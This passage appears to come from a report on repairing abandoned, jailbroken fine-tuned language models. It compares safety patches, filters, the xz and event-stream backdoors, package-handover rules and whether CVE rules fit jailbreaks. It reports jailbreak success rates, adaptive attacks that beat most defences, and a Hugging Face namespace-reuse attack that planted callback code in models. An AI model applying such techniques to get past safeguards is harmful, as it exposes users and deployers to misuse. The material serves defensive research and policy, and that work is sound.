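Fine-tuning lowered the first weight by 0.2, and the repair restores it. The second weight doesn't affect safety here, so the repair leaves it unchanged. The third weight keeps half of its change from fine-tuning. Adding the whole safety vector (γ = 1) would have returned the third weight to 0.5, erasing all of that change, and raised the first weight to 1.0, past its aligned value.

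Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the damaged model as the aligned model plus the useful training, minus some multiple λ (lambda) of the safety vector. The repair adds back a multiple γ (gamma) of that vector, so it is exact if γ equals λ. Nobody knows λ for a real model, and the loss of safety may not lie exactly along one vector, so the repairer has to choose γ by experiment.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they had fine-tuned for five purposes. They asked each version 550 harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original aligned model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. The models below were fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each task score comes from a different test, so these scores are comparable only within a row.

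| Purpose of the fine-tune | Harmful answers before repair | Harmful answers after repair | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0% | 15.0% | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Hindi | 21.2% | 6.2% | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| English | 33.2% | 13.5% | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Code | 46.4% | 20.9% | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 31.1% | 10.5% | 26.4 | 26.4 |

The repair removed more than half of the harmful answers in every case and slightly reduced task performance. It worked better on models in which the researchers had retrained all the weights, lowering the average share of harmful answers from 22.2% to 4.7%. A variant that first discards a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes helped slightly more on this test.

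The researchers had used some of these same questions to make the safety vector, which could make the result look better than it is. On a second set of questions covering different topics, the share of harmful answers from the LoRA models still fell from 18.2% to 5.9%. The method worked less well in other languages. When the researchers asked the Chinese and English fine-tunes the questions in Vietnamese, the repaired LoRA models still gave harmful answers to 27% of them.

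### Patches that fit many fine-tuned models

Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same safety vectors for all five purposes, which suggests that one developer could make a patch for a whole family of derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* tested their method, RESTA, on the public Llama-3.2-1B derivatives in its audit. RESTA raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 56.7, a smaller improvement than Bhardwaj and colleagues had found on models they made themselves.

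*Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that raised the score to 59.3. To make it, the researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through the aligned base model and recorded its internal state for each. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction associated with harmful requests, and the patch makes the model respond more strongly along that direction. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for models of this size. Deployers can attach the patch to any fine-tune of the same base and remove it if it causes problems.

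Patching made three of the eight Llama models worse overall, counting both safety and usefulness. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, lost 1.8 points with the standard patch but gained 0.5 when the researchers rebuilt the patch with a different set of harmless requests. On derivatives of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6. The paper advises organisations to test before and after patching, and treats an untested patch as at most a stopgap.

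The scores are uncertain because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. For the small models, relying on a single judge could change an apparent gain in safety into a loss.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, doubt that one fixed correction can work for every fine-tuned model. They trained pairs of adapters for eight professional fields. Each pair differed only in whether the training data included safety examples, so the difference between the two adapters showed what correction that field needed. The corrections for different fields were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, on a measure where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

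This seems to conflict with RESTA's success across five purposes, but the studies started with different kinds of models, which may explain the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues began with an aligned model that had lost some of its refusals. Arazzi and colleagues did not test RESTA itself, and they used base models that had never learned to refuse, so an adapter had to supply all of that behaviour.

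Their own solution is a translator, a program that reads an unsafe adapter and produces a corrected version. Someone has to train the translator once for each base model, but a deployer can then apply it without training data. In the laboratory it cut average attack success from about 70% to 13%. The researchers also tested it on 14 adapters that others had published on Hugging Face. Twelve of them improved, but the share of misuse requests that got a harmful, coherent answer fell only from 49% to 35%. The translator helped least with adapters that had many parts whose dimensions it could not handle.

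Wang and colleagues' SafeGene is a compromise between using one fixed patch for every model and making a new one for each. It adds the same safety adapter to every fine-tune in a family, then uses a few safety examples to adjust the adapter's strength in each selected layer. Attack success fell by 11.5 points on average, but the drop ranged from 26 points for one Qwen model to less than 3 for one Llama model.

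In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) patch a model without changing its weights, by placing 50 learned vectors before the user's text in its input. For Llama-2-7B, these vectors add 0.003% to the number of weights. They train the vectors on the answers of a safer model, which can belong to a different family. In one test, the patch reduced toxic output by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter about 200 times as large.

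The researchers had trouble fixing two faults at once. Before any patch, every test prompt produced toxic text at least some of the time. A patch against toxicity reduced the share of prompts that did so to 43%, but averaging that patch with a second one for gender bias brought the share back to 100%. Training a single patch on both problems in turn worked better, with 58%. Whoever issues a patch for one jailbreak may therefore have to maintain it, retraining it when the next jailbreak appears.

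The methods differ in what they need and what they cost:

| Method | What the patch maker needs | Work for each fine-tuned model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA, from Bhardwaj and colleagues | The aligned base and an unaligned copy | Add the vector | Task scores 2.4% lower for LoRA models and 0.5% lower for fully retrained ones |
| *Safety Direction Adapter* | The aligned base and sample requests | Attach the patch | More refusals of harmless requests, especially in larger models |
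| Translator, from Arazzi and colleagues | Many pairs of safe and unsafe adapters for the same base | Run the adapter through the translator | 3.7 points of accuracy on average |
| SafeGene, from Wang and colleagues | An aligned model and a weakened copy | Adjust the strength in each selected layer | At most 1.2 points of task accuracy |
| Learned input, from Arif and colleagues | A safer model to imitate | Train a new patch, which took 1.7 hours in one test | About 2.5% more computation per answer |

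In principle, an outsider can use any of these methods without the uploader's consent or the original training data. All but the last require knowing which base model the fine-tune came from, because the patch has to match the shape of the model's weights.

### Moving an old fine-tune to a newer base

If a newer version of the base model already resists the jailbreak, someone could transfer the old fine-tuning to it. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) does this with the same kind of arithmetic as RESTA, subtracting the old base's weights from the old fine-tune's and adding the difference to the new base's. Without further training, the result often performed about as well as the new base fine-tuned directly. The method can also transfer fine-tuning from a newer version back to an older one.

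That work did not test safety. RESTA's equations suggest that if the old fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, that weakening is part of the difference, so adding the difference to the new base would transfer it along with the useful training. The new model would need its own safety test and perhaps its own patch.

The method also needs two versions that are similar enough for the sum to make sense. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) offers another way to transfer fine-tuning without new data, but leaves models with different numbers of layers to future work. *Heirloom* (2026) studies how to keep a phone's personalised model through upgrades. In one upgrade of a model called Phi, the researchers copied over the parts of an old adapter that still fitted, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points and stayed 16.8 points below that of the vendor's own adapter for the new version.

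### Filters around the model

A deployer can also add a filter without changing the model. The filter is usually a second model that checks each request or answer and blocks the harmful ones. It works with any derivative, even one whose base model nobody has recorded. A filter doesn't alter the model's knowledge, but it may block legitimate questions, which could be a serious nuisance for a medical or security model. Casper and colleagues consider filters very valuable to release alongside open weights.

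How well filters withstand a determined user is less clear. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences for language models. Fixed sets of attacks often had success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The figure covers defences in general, not just filters, but it is a good reason to distrust a filter that has passed only a fixed test.

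Cisco's results also suggest that a filter may miss a harmful request spread over a conversation if it examines each message separately. Cisco recommends filters that take earlier messages into account.

Two filters can also classify the same answer differently. Arazzi and colleagues checked their models' output with two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and SecureBreak. For the unrepaired Mistral-7B adapters, Llama Guard 3 marked 74% of the answers to harmful requests as unsafe and SecureBreak marked 54%. The researchers used the classifiers only to measure harm, but as an output filter, Llama Guard 3 would have blocked far more answers than SecureBreak.

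Even so, a filter is probably the best first response for someone running an abandoned model. They can install it as soon as the jailbreak becomes known, without waiting for a patch that fits the model. A patch then adds protection inside the model for the cases the filter misses.

### Testing and delivering a repair

The repair experiments measure usefulness with general tests or with questions from a broad field. *EnchTable* (2025), for instance, transferred safety training to public derivatives of Llama 3 for code, mathematics and medicine, and measured their performance in those fields and their rates of unsafe answers. Deployers often need to know whether a patched model can still do a narrower task. If someone fine-tuned a model on a shop's support conversations, a mathematics score won't show whether the patched version still explains the refund rules correctly.

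An average can also hide a large loss in a single model. The translator's average loss of 3.7 points includes a loss of 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The uploader would have known best what to check, and may be the only person with the original training data. Once the uploader is gone, each deployer has to write its own tests and run them on its copy.

None of the experiments includes a way to get the repair to people who already run the model. The researchers pick a model, load the patch and measure the result. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a library with one patch per model family, which would make a patch easier to find. But many derivatives do not list a parent model, so their users would not know which patch to use.

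Someone who repairs a fine-tune by changing its full-precision weights would also have to remake its quantised copies. Arif and colleagues' learned input may suit these copies better, since they tested it on models stored at 4-bit precision, but the software that loads them would have to support the input.

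## The xz backdoor and the handover of neglected projects

When a maintainer has gone, someone else can take over. Open-source programmers often do this, and some of their organisations have written rules for it. But a new maintainer can do harm. In 2024 a helper who had become a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, put a backdoor (a hidden way into machines running the tool) into two releases.

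The xz project was understaffed but not abandoned. Its author still answered his email, and an attacker had planted the flaw. The case is therefore better evidence about the danger of a rushed handover than about old flaws that nobody repairs. The repair is also relevant, because people protected users without the maintainers' help.

### How a stranger became a maintainer of xz

Lasse Collin and several others designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008. It makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip format, and Linux developers came to use it in many places, including the kernel, the core of the system. The project's website, Tukaani, lists half a dozen people as active in the early years. By 2022 Collin was struggling to keep up with the C and Java versions of the software.

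The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and later sent more. In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for the delay, saying that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

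The complaints grew harsher in June. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things had limited what he could do. He added that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin give up one of the two versions. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

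Kumar and Ens probably did not exist. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses behind the complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the attacker invented Kumar and Ens to push Collin into sharing control.

Jia Tan gained that control in stages:

| Date | What Jia Tan could do |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Receive bug reports sent to the project |
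| December 2022 | Add changes directly to the source code |
| March 2023 | Publish releases, and receive the bugs found by Google's automated testing service |
| January 2024 | Edit the xz web page |

Each step was reasonable given what Collin knew. Jia Tan had done useful work for more than a year before publishing a release, which is longer than many volunteers wait. On 20 March 2024, when two backdoored releases were already out, Collin named Jia Tan as "the other maintainer" in a *MAINTAINERS* message to the Linux kernel's developers.

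### Discovery by chance

Jia Tan had published version 5.6.0 on 24 February and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Both contained hidden code that could let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in.

Most Linux users get such software from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Fedora that packages programs from their authors and sends out updates. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora packager to get the new version included. Accounts with no other history, much like those of 2022, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian did so on 27 March.

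The next day Andres Freund, a database developer, reported the backdoor privately. In his public message of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins on his Debian machines using too much processing power. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version installed and 0.3 seconds without it. He added that he was not a security researcher and had at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package.

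Once he saw that the code came from the xz project itself, he did not report it there because one of the project's maintainers seemed to be involved. He instead told Debian's security team and then a private mailing list that several distributions use for security reports. Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, assigned the identifier CVE-2024-3094. OSV's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024) gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0.

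### Who repaired xz, and how fast

Debian replaced the package on 28 March, the day Freund reported the problem and a day before it became public. According to Debian's advisory, Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, the compromised packages had reached only the testing, unstable and experimental branches, not the stable version that most servers run. Debian went back to the code of version 5.4.5 but labelled the package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. Because that label ranks as newer than 5.6.1, machines with the compromised version install the older code as an ordinary update.

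According to AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*, openSUSE's continuously updated editions carried the bad versions from 7 to 28 March, and Kali Linux carried them from 26 to 29 March. Fedora had included them in its development branch and in the beta of Fedora 40. Freund called it lucky that distributions had not yet widely adopted the new versions and had mostly limited them to pre-release systems.

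After going back to version 5.4.5, Debian was still relying on some of the attacker's earlier work, because that version came out after Collin's last release of January 2023, when Jia Tan was already publishing releases. Debian also halted its package builds to set up its build machines from scratch. In a message that a colleague, Corbet, quoted in reply, one Linux kernel developer asked the others not to accept any code from Jia Tan or Collin until they fully understood the attack.

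GitHub, which hosted the source code, disabled the xz repositories and suspended both maintainers' accounts. This stopped downloads from there but also locked out Collin, the person best placed to clean up. He could still work because he had kept sole control of the project's main website and of a second copy of the code on his own server. Solar Designer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, preserved Collin's first public statement, made by 30 March, in which he identified the two bad releases and said that Jia Tan had created and signed them.

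According to Collin's *XZ Utils backdoor* (2024), GitHub restored his account on 2 April and made the repositories available again by 9 April. He reviewed the code and published clean releases on 29 May, two months after distributions had begun protecting their users. The release notes, reproduced in Red Hat Bugzilla's *xz-5.6.2 is available* (2024), list the removal of the backdoor first.

The XZ Utils author list now has an entry for Jia Tan, a co-maintainer who "suddenly disappeared" when the backdoor came to light. Staffing has improved a little, but Tukaani still describes xz as mostly a one-person project, with a Gentoo developer as supporting maintainer.

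Some copies of the backdoor survived in container images, which a package update doesn't change. Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that in August 2025 the security company Binarly found it in several old Debian images on the download site Docker Hub. Debian declined to remove them and said it had left them there as historical artefacts.

### What distributors had that model hubs lack

Like someone who finds a jailbreak in an abandoned model, Freund could not usefully report the flaw to the person who published the software. But users got the software through distributors, who had their own copy of the package, the authority to change it and an update system that users' machines already trusted. Distributors could use all three without the consent of Collin or Jia Tan.

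A hub usually has no such role, because it passes on the uploader's own files. The closest equivalents to distributors are the makers of loading software and the cloud companies that offer other people's models in their own catalogues. They can drop a model or substitute another, but only for people who get the model through them.

Debian also had an older version of xz without the backdoor. The attacker had added the backdoor recently, so going back to that version removed it with little disruption. A jailbreak in a fine-tuned model may have worked since the first upload, and may come from the base model. In that case there is no earlier good version to restore, and someone has to make and test a new one.

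Debian's gradual release process also helped. Before new packages reach the stable version, they go through branches whose users expect problems, which gave Freund time to notice the slow logins. But when an uploader replaces a model on a hub, anyone who requests the latest version gets the new file immediately.

### A complete handover: event-stream

At xz the original author stayed on, so the attacker was one of two maintainers. Dominic Tarr fully handed over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package he had written but no longer used. In 2018 a stranger offered by email to maintain it, and Tarr gave him the right to publish new versions. The new maintainer made event-stream depend on another package, which later received code for stealing bitcoin from users of the Copay digital wallet. npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, removed the malicious package after users discovered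 the code that November.

Tarr's decision is easy to understand, because he had no use for the package, many other people did, and somebody was offering to do the work. Without a successor, event-stream would have stayed as it was, probably with a growing list of unrepaired bugs. But developers whose programs depended on event-stream trusted its name, and the stranger acquired that trust along with the work.

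Both attackers waited before doing anything harmful, and both gained access from an owner who agreed to give it. Software organisations' rules for abandoned projects mostly deal instead with owners who do not answer at all.

### Debian's rules for orphaned packages

Debian's rules apply to its own packagers, the volunteers who prepare other people's programs for the distribution. If Collin had vanished, Debian could not have appointed a new author of xz, but it could have kept repairing its own copy.

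According to Debian Wiki's *Orphaning a package*, a packager who gives up a package is supposed to name Debian's quality-assurance group as the maintainer, upload the package with that change and file a public notice that it is orphaned. A packager who can carry on for a while posts a request for adoption instead. Under Debian's policy, quoted in the forum thread *Releasing repositories form "other" people*, the project as a whole counts as the maintainer of an orphaned package until a volunteer takes over, so somebody is responsible for reading reports about it. A hub has no comparable default for a model whose uploader is absent.

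Many packagers stop without giving notice. Debian has a team that deals with missing packagers, and a quicker procedure called salvaging for a single neglected package. According to the Debian Wiki, to be salvaged, a package must need work that requires a new upload and show at least one specific sign of neglect. Six months without visible activity is enough, as is a year without an upload from the maintainer if someone else made the last one.

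The volunteer announces the plan publicly and waits 21 days. If the maintainer objects, the process ends. The volunteer should interpret ambiguous signs of activity in the maintainer's favour, and even a request for help counts as activity. These limits also protect volunteers who follow them from being accused of hijacking the project.

Debian also allows a non-maintainer upload, in which someone other than the maintainer publishes a fix without taking over the package. This may be all users need for a single security flaw. But according to Debian's slides on package maintenance (2025), it doesn't provide anyone to handle the next one.

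The same slides report that about 80% of the maintainers contacted in a bug-fixing initiative did not respond. The slides call these statistics "not so solid", and such initiatives tend to deal with neglected packages, so the figure can't be applied to Debian's maintainers in general. Still, it suggests that even a distribution with procedures for almost every stage of neglect has trouble finding enough people to carry them out. The slides also say that few volunteers work on modernising old packages, partly because the procedures are frustrating.

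### PyPI's rules for taking over a name

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is closer to a model hub, because authors upload their own packages there and users' programs fetch them by name. PyPI's policy on abandoned package names, PEP 541, took effect after Python's packaging working group approved it in March 2018.

Under PyPI's *Name Retention*, a project counts as abandoned only if the owner is unreachable, has published no release for twelve months and has shown no activity on the project's home page. PyPI's staff must try to contact the owner at least three times, using the addresses in the account, the package and its documentation, and they stop trying after six weeks.

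A volunteer who wants to continue the project must also have tried to reach the owner, must show improvements made in a separate copy, and must explain why publishing that copy under a new name would not be enough. PyPI's staff can still refuse. They never transfer a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach, even one who has ignored other people's fixes.

| | Salvaging a Debian package | Continuing a PyPI project |
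|---|---|---|
| Evidence of neglect | Unfinished work, plus a sign such as six months without visible activity | No release for twelve months and no activity on the home page |
| Contact with the owner | Public notice, with 21 days to object | At least three attempts by PyPI's staff, who stop after six weeks |
| What the volunteer must show | That the package meets the criteria | Improvements in a separate copy, and a reason why a new name won't do |
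| Effect of the owner's objection | The process ends | PyPI refuses the transfer |

PyPI sets stricter conditions for someone who wants to use an abandoned project's name for a different project. The new project must already exist and be notable, and download figures must indicate that nobody is using the old one. Van Rossum (2018), in *PEP 541*, recalled that mypy, a tool for checking Python code, got its PyPI name from an old, inactive project whose owner didn't answer emails.

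While PyPI's users were still discussing the policy, Rose (2017) objected in *RFC 2* that an installer might suddenly fetch a different project under a familiar name. Requesting an exact version gives some protection, but he expected problems even then if the old and new projects used the same version numbers. The old releases stay on PyPI after a transfer, according to the forum discussion *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*, but the new owner can delete them.

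PyPI does not remove a project just because its owner has abandoned it. It removes malware, but its list of grounds for removal does not include accidental security flaws. An abandoned package with a known flaw can therefore stay available indefinitely if no volunteer takes it over.

Neither set of rules would have stopped the takeover of xz or event-stream, because Collin and Tarr were both reachable and accepted the new maintainers. The conditions mainly protect absent owners from losing their projects unfairly, and meeting them can't show what a volunteer intends to do later. Jia Tan could easily have met PyPI's requirement to show evidence of improvements. The Debian Wiki acknowledges that salvaging relies on honest maintainers and leaves other procedures to deal with deliberate harm.

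### Strangers under a deleted name

On Hugging Face, a stranger could take over a model's address without any review. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, Unit 42, 2025) found that after a user or organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name. A model's address consists of the account name and the model name, so the new owner of the account name could create a model at the old address. Any program that still requested the original model would then download the new owner's files.

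If an owner deletes a model without moving it first, programs that use it stop working until someone recreates it, so the people who run them have a chance to notice. The danger is harder to see if the owner moves the model to another account and then deletes the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops and the programs silently switch to the stranger's version.

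Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues offered several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each test, they registered the name of one of these deleted accounts and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. The code ran on both services when they deployed the models, but on Google's it reached only a dedicated container with limited access. They later removed the code from the models.

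They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them well known, that referred to models at addresses a stranger could claim. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several such models.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Google can therefore withdraw a model from new deployments on its platform even though it is neither the uploader nor the hub. The block doesn't replace the missing model or affect copies elsewhere.

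Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change by either company. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also reports no change other than Google's daily check. In September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

PyPI transfers a project name only after weeks of attempts to contact its owner, and it asks what the newcomer has done. Saraf and Balassiano found that Hugging Face required only that the old account no longer exist. Deleting an unused account, perhaps to avoid leaving neglected models online, could therefore put users in more danger than abandoning it. TheBloke's old conversions, for example, are still under his account, so a stranger could not replace them this way.

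The researchers advise developers to request a specific revision of a model, identified by a long code, or to keep their own copy. Either measure would prevent an attacker from silently replacing the model, but it would also keep repairs from arriving automatically, because the program would continue to load the old weights. Developers who follow this advice need another way to hear about jailbreaks and must then decide when to change versions.

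### Could a volunteer adopt an abandoned model?

Hugging Face lets an owner transfer a model to another account. This helps an uploader who wants to leave responsibly, but not a volunteer who can't get a reply from the owner. Re-registering a deleted name doesn't amount to taking over the model either, because the newcomer doesn't receive the old repository and nobody checks what they upload in its place. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would ever transfer an unresponsive owner's model to a volunteer, or on what conditions.

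The hypothetical chat model with 40,000 monthly downloads could probably meet PyPI's conditions. Its uploader has been silent for 18 months. A volunteer could retrain the model to resist the jailbreak and publish the new version separately, with test results. The volunteer would also have a good reason not to rely on a new name, because people and programs would keep downloading the flawed version from the old address.

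If Hugging Face staff transferred the repository to the volunteer's account, the site's existing redirect would send requests for the old address to the new one. The old account name would have to stay reserved, or a stranger could register it and break the redirect.

The repair would still not reach saved copies or programs pinned to an earlier revision. A volunteer might also have to take over or replace several quantised copies in other people's repositories.

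Adoption would give the volunteer considerable power over users who don't know the model has a new owner. Other programmers could read most of what Jia Tan contributed to xz, and they still missed the backdoor for almost five weeks. Nobody can read a weights file that way, so a new owner could upload a model that refuses the reported jailbreak and passes the usual tests but behaves badly on requests nobody thought to test.

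For a single jailbreak, something like Debian's non-maintainer upload looks safer than a handover. The hub, or a group it trusts, could publish one tested repair and put a notice on the old model's page, while keeping the original available for comparison. The volunteer who made the repair would not gain the right to publish later versions. But someone at the hub would have to judge the repair, and the hub would become partly responsible for a model it did not make.

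## The CVE rules, applied to an abandoned fine-tuned model

If nobody takes over the hypothetical chat model, outsiders can still give its flaw a public identifier. For software, this is usually a CVE ID, such as CVE-2024-3094 for the xz backdoor. The people who built the CVE system did not have jailbreaks in mind, and its rules were written mainly for software, so whether a jailbreak gets an ID depends on how others interpret those rules.

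### What a CVE ID does, and who assigns it

A CVE ID contains a year and a number. It points to a short public record that names at least one affected product, gives the type of weakness and links to a public account of the problem. Assigning an ID doesn't fix the problem. In the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security describes CVE as a naming system. Another speaker, Ray Carney of Tenable, points out that a record doesn't show which vulnerability an organisation should deal with first.

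A shared name still helps defenders match advisories, scanner results and patches from different companies, as Keller explains in *No CVE, no problem?*. A company that keeps an inventory of its software can automatically check it against new records. Someone with a model file on a laptop probably has no inventory, so an ID would help them only if somebody else, such as the maker of the software that loads the model, acted on it.

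CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs. There are more than 530 of them (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), including software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. Each publishes a scope stating what it covers, and organisations called Roots supervise them. If no other CNA covers a product, or the responsible one doesn't act, a CNA of last resort can assign the ID. One of these is MITRE, the American non-profit that also serves as the Program's secretariat.

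The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) bind all CNAs. Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules use MUST for obligations, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Many of the rules that matter for a jailbreak are only recommendations, so two careful CNAs could answer the same request differently.

### Is the jailbreak a vulnerability?

The first half of the definition in rule 4.1 covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half, after a semicolon, describes conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether the second half widens the first or only restates it.

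Suppose the jailbreak gets the chat model to write instructions for a crime. The first half fits poorly, because the person who typed the jailbreak has not read any secret data, altered anyone's files or stopped anything from running. The second half fits if the model's refusals count as a security policy, but "safety policy" seems a more natural name for them. Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, or another violation of security policy, so the answer again depends on whether refusals are a security policy.

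The answer may depend on how the model is used. If a shop connects the chat model to its order records and a jailbreak makes it reveal another customer's address, that is a loss of confidentiality. But the obvious fix is to the shop's application, which gave the model access to every customer's records.

Rule 4.1.1 advises CNAs to agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, noted that this deference to the product's owner works less well for AI, because different organisations may own the base model and the fine-tuned version. The chat model's uploader is absent and won't give an opinion, but if the model card promises that the model refuses certain requests, the researcher can cite that as an explicit policy. Otherwise the researcher would have to rely on the base model's policy,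 which the uploader may never have adopted.

Rule 4.1.6 is a more direct obstacle. It advises CNAs not to treat bypassing "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A virus scanner is one such technique, since everyone expects some malware to get past it. A filter around a chat model fits this description well. Safety training fits less well, but it is certainly imperfect, as Cisco showed when it got past the safeguards of all eight models it tested.

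The rule has exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented a technique. The second exception might help if the base model resists the jailbreak and the fine-tuned version does not, because the researcher can then argue that safety training works in general but that this uploader damaged it.

Two other rules make a refusal harder. Under rule 4.2.3, whose examples include AI, a CNA must not decide based only on the type of technology, so it can't reject the request just because the product is a model. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such issues develops, the Program must consider changing its rules.

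This preference for assigning applies only when a CNA is undecided, not when it has concluded from rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 that there is no vulnerability. If a jailbreak only produces forbidden text, refusing an ID is probably easier to defend than assigning one. The case for an ID is stronger when fine-tuning introduced the weakness, or when the model's behavior contradicts a specific promise in its model card.

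### Who assigns an ID when the uploader is not a CNA

Rule 4.2.1 gives the first opportunity to assign an ID to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's supplier. The chat model's uploader is a private person and not a CNA. The base model's developer may be a CNA, but a supplier's scope normally covers its own products, and rule 4.2.16.1 forbids CNAs to assign outside their scope. The developer could assign an ID for a weakness in its base model, but probably not for one that the uploader introduced.

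Some research organisations are CNAs for flaws they discover in products no other CNA covers, so a researcher who works for one could get a CVE ID from it. Anyone else would go to a CNA of last resort.

The rules set time limits for vulnerabilities that are already public. Suppose the base model has the weakness, its developer is a CNA, and the researcher publishes the problem and requests an ID at noon on Monday. If the developer refuses or has not replied by noon on Thursday, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must have another CNA assign the ID within 72 hours of learning that the developer did not act. If the Root learns at noon on Thursday that the developer has not replied, that deadline is noon on Sunday.

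These limits apply to CNAs, so the uploader's silence doesn't trigger them. It doesn't prevent a CNA from assigning an ID either, because nobody needs the uploader's permission. Rule 4.2.1 sets no 72-hour limit for a flaw that is still private, although CNAs must answer requests "in a timely manner".

Under rule 4.3.2, a CNA that assigns an ID for somebody else's product should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier. A CNA of last resort may skip this for suppliers that are not CNAs, and it may assign the ID without publishing an advisory. Skipping the notice makes little difference for the chat model, since the researcher has already tried to reach the uploader. If the CNA publishes no advisory, though, the researcher may have to write the only public explanation. The rules do not require anyone to tell the hub or the people who downloaded the model.

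A researcher who requests an ID also commits to public disclosure. If nobody discloses the vulnerability, the CNA must reject the ID, and the record itself can't be the first disclosure. The disclosure has to describe the specific problem, but it doesn't seem to need the text of a working jailbreak. The researcher could name the model, the affected version and the kind of harmful output, and keep the prompt private.

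The CVE Program is testing a faster way to assign CVE IDs to flaws that AI companies find. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a participating company can assign and publish an ID 72 hours after contacting a supplier that is not a CNA, if no other CNA has done so. The Program recommends that participants prioritize products with a large impact, including those whose suppliers don't respond, and asks them to propose a fix or another protection where feasible. A participant could use the pilot for the chat model, but only after deciding that the jailbreak is a vulnerability.

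### When no fix will come

Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, and rule 4.2.17 applies this to end-of-life products. If every product in a record has stopped receiving fixes, the CNA must add the tag "unsupported-when-assigned". VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, cites CVE-2024-8460 as one of the records it has tagged this way.

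The CVE Program's *Process for Assigning CVE IDs to End of Life EOL Products* (2020) explains that these products get IDs because many organisations still run them and need to know that they are vulnerable and that no patch is coming. Users of an abandoned model need much the same warning. A supplier can decline to assign the ID itself, but the Program's *End of Life EOL Assignment Process* says the supplier can't stop the Program from having one assigned.

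The procedure relies on more of the product's history than a model hub usually records. Software companies often announce when support will end, but the chat model's uploader announced nothing and may never have promised fixes. But the tag depends only on whether the product still receives fixes, so a CNA could reasonably apply it after 18 months without a reply. If the uploader later repaired the model, the CNA should update the record, but the tag would remain correct because it describes the model's status when the CNA assigned the ID.

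Abandonment alone doesn't qualify a model for a CVE ID. In January 2025, Open Source Security's *CVE for end of life* reported that the Node.js project had filed several IDs for old versions only because they were out of support. Some people welcomed this as a way to warn users, but it was against the CVE rules, and the current version of the rules explicitly forbids it. A hub therefore couldn't use CVE IDs to mark all its abandoned models, because each model would need a vulnerability of its own.

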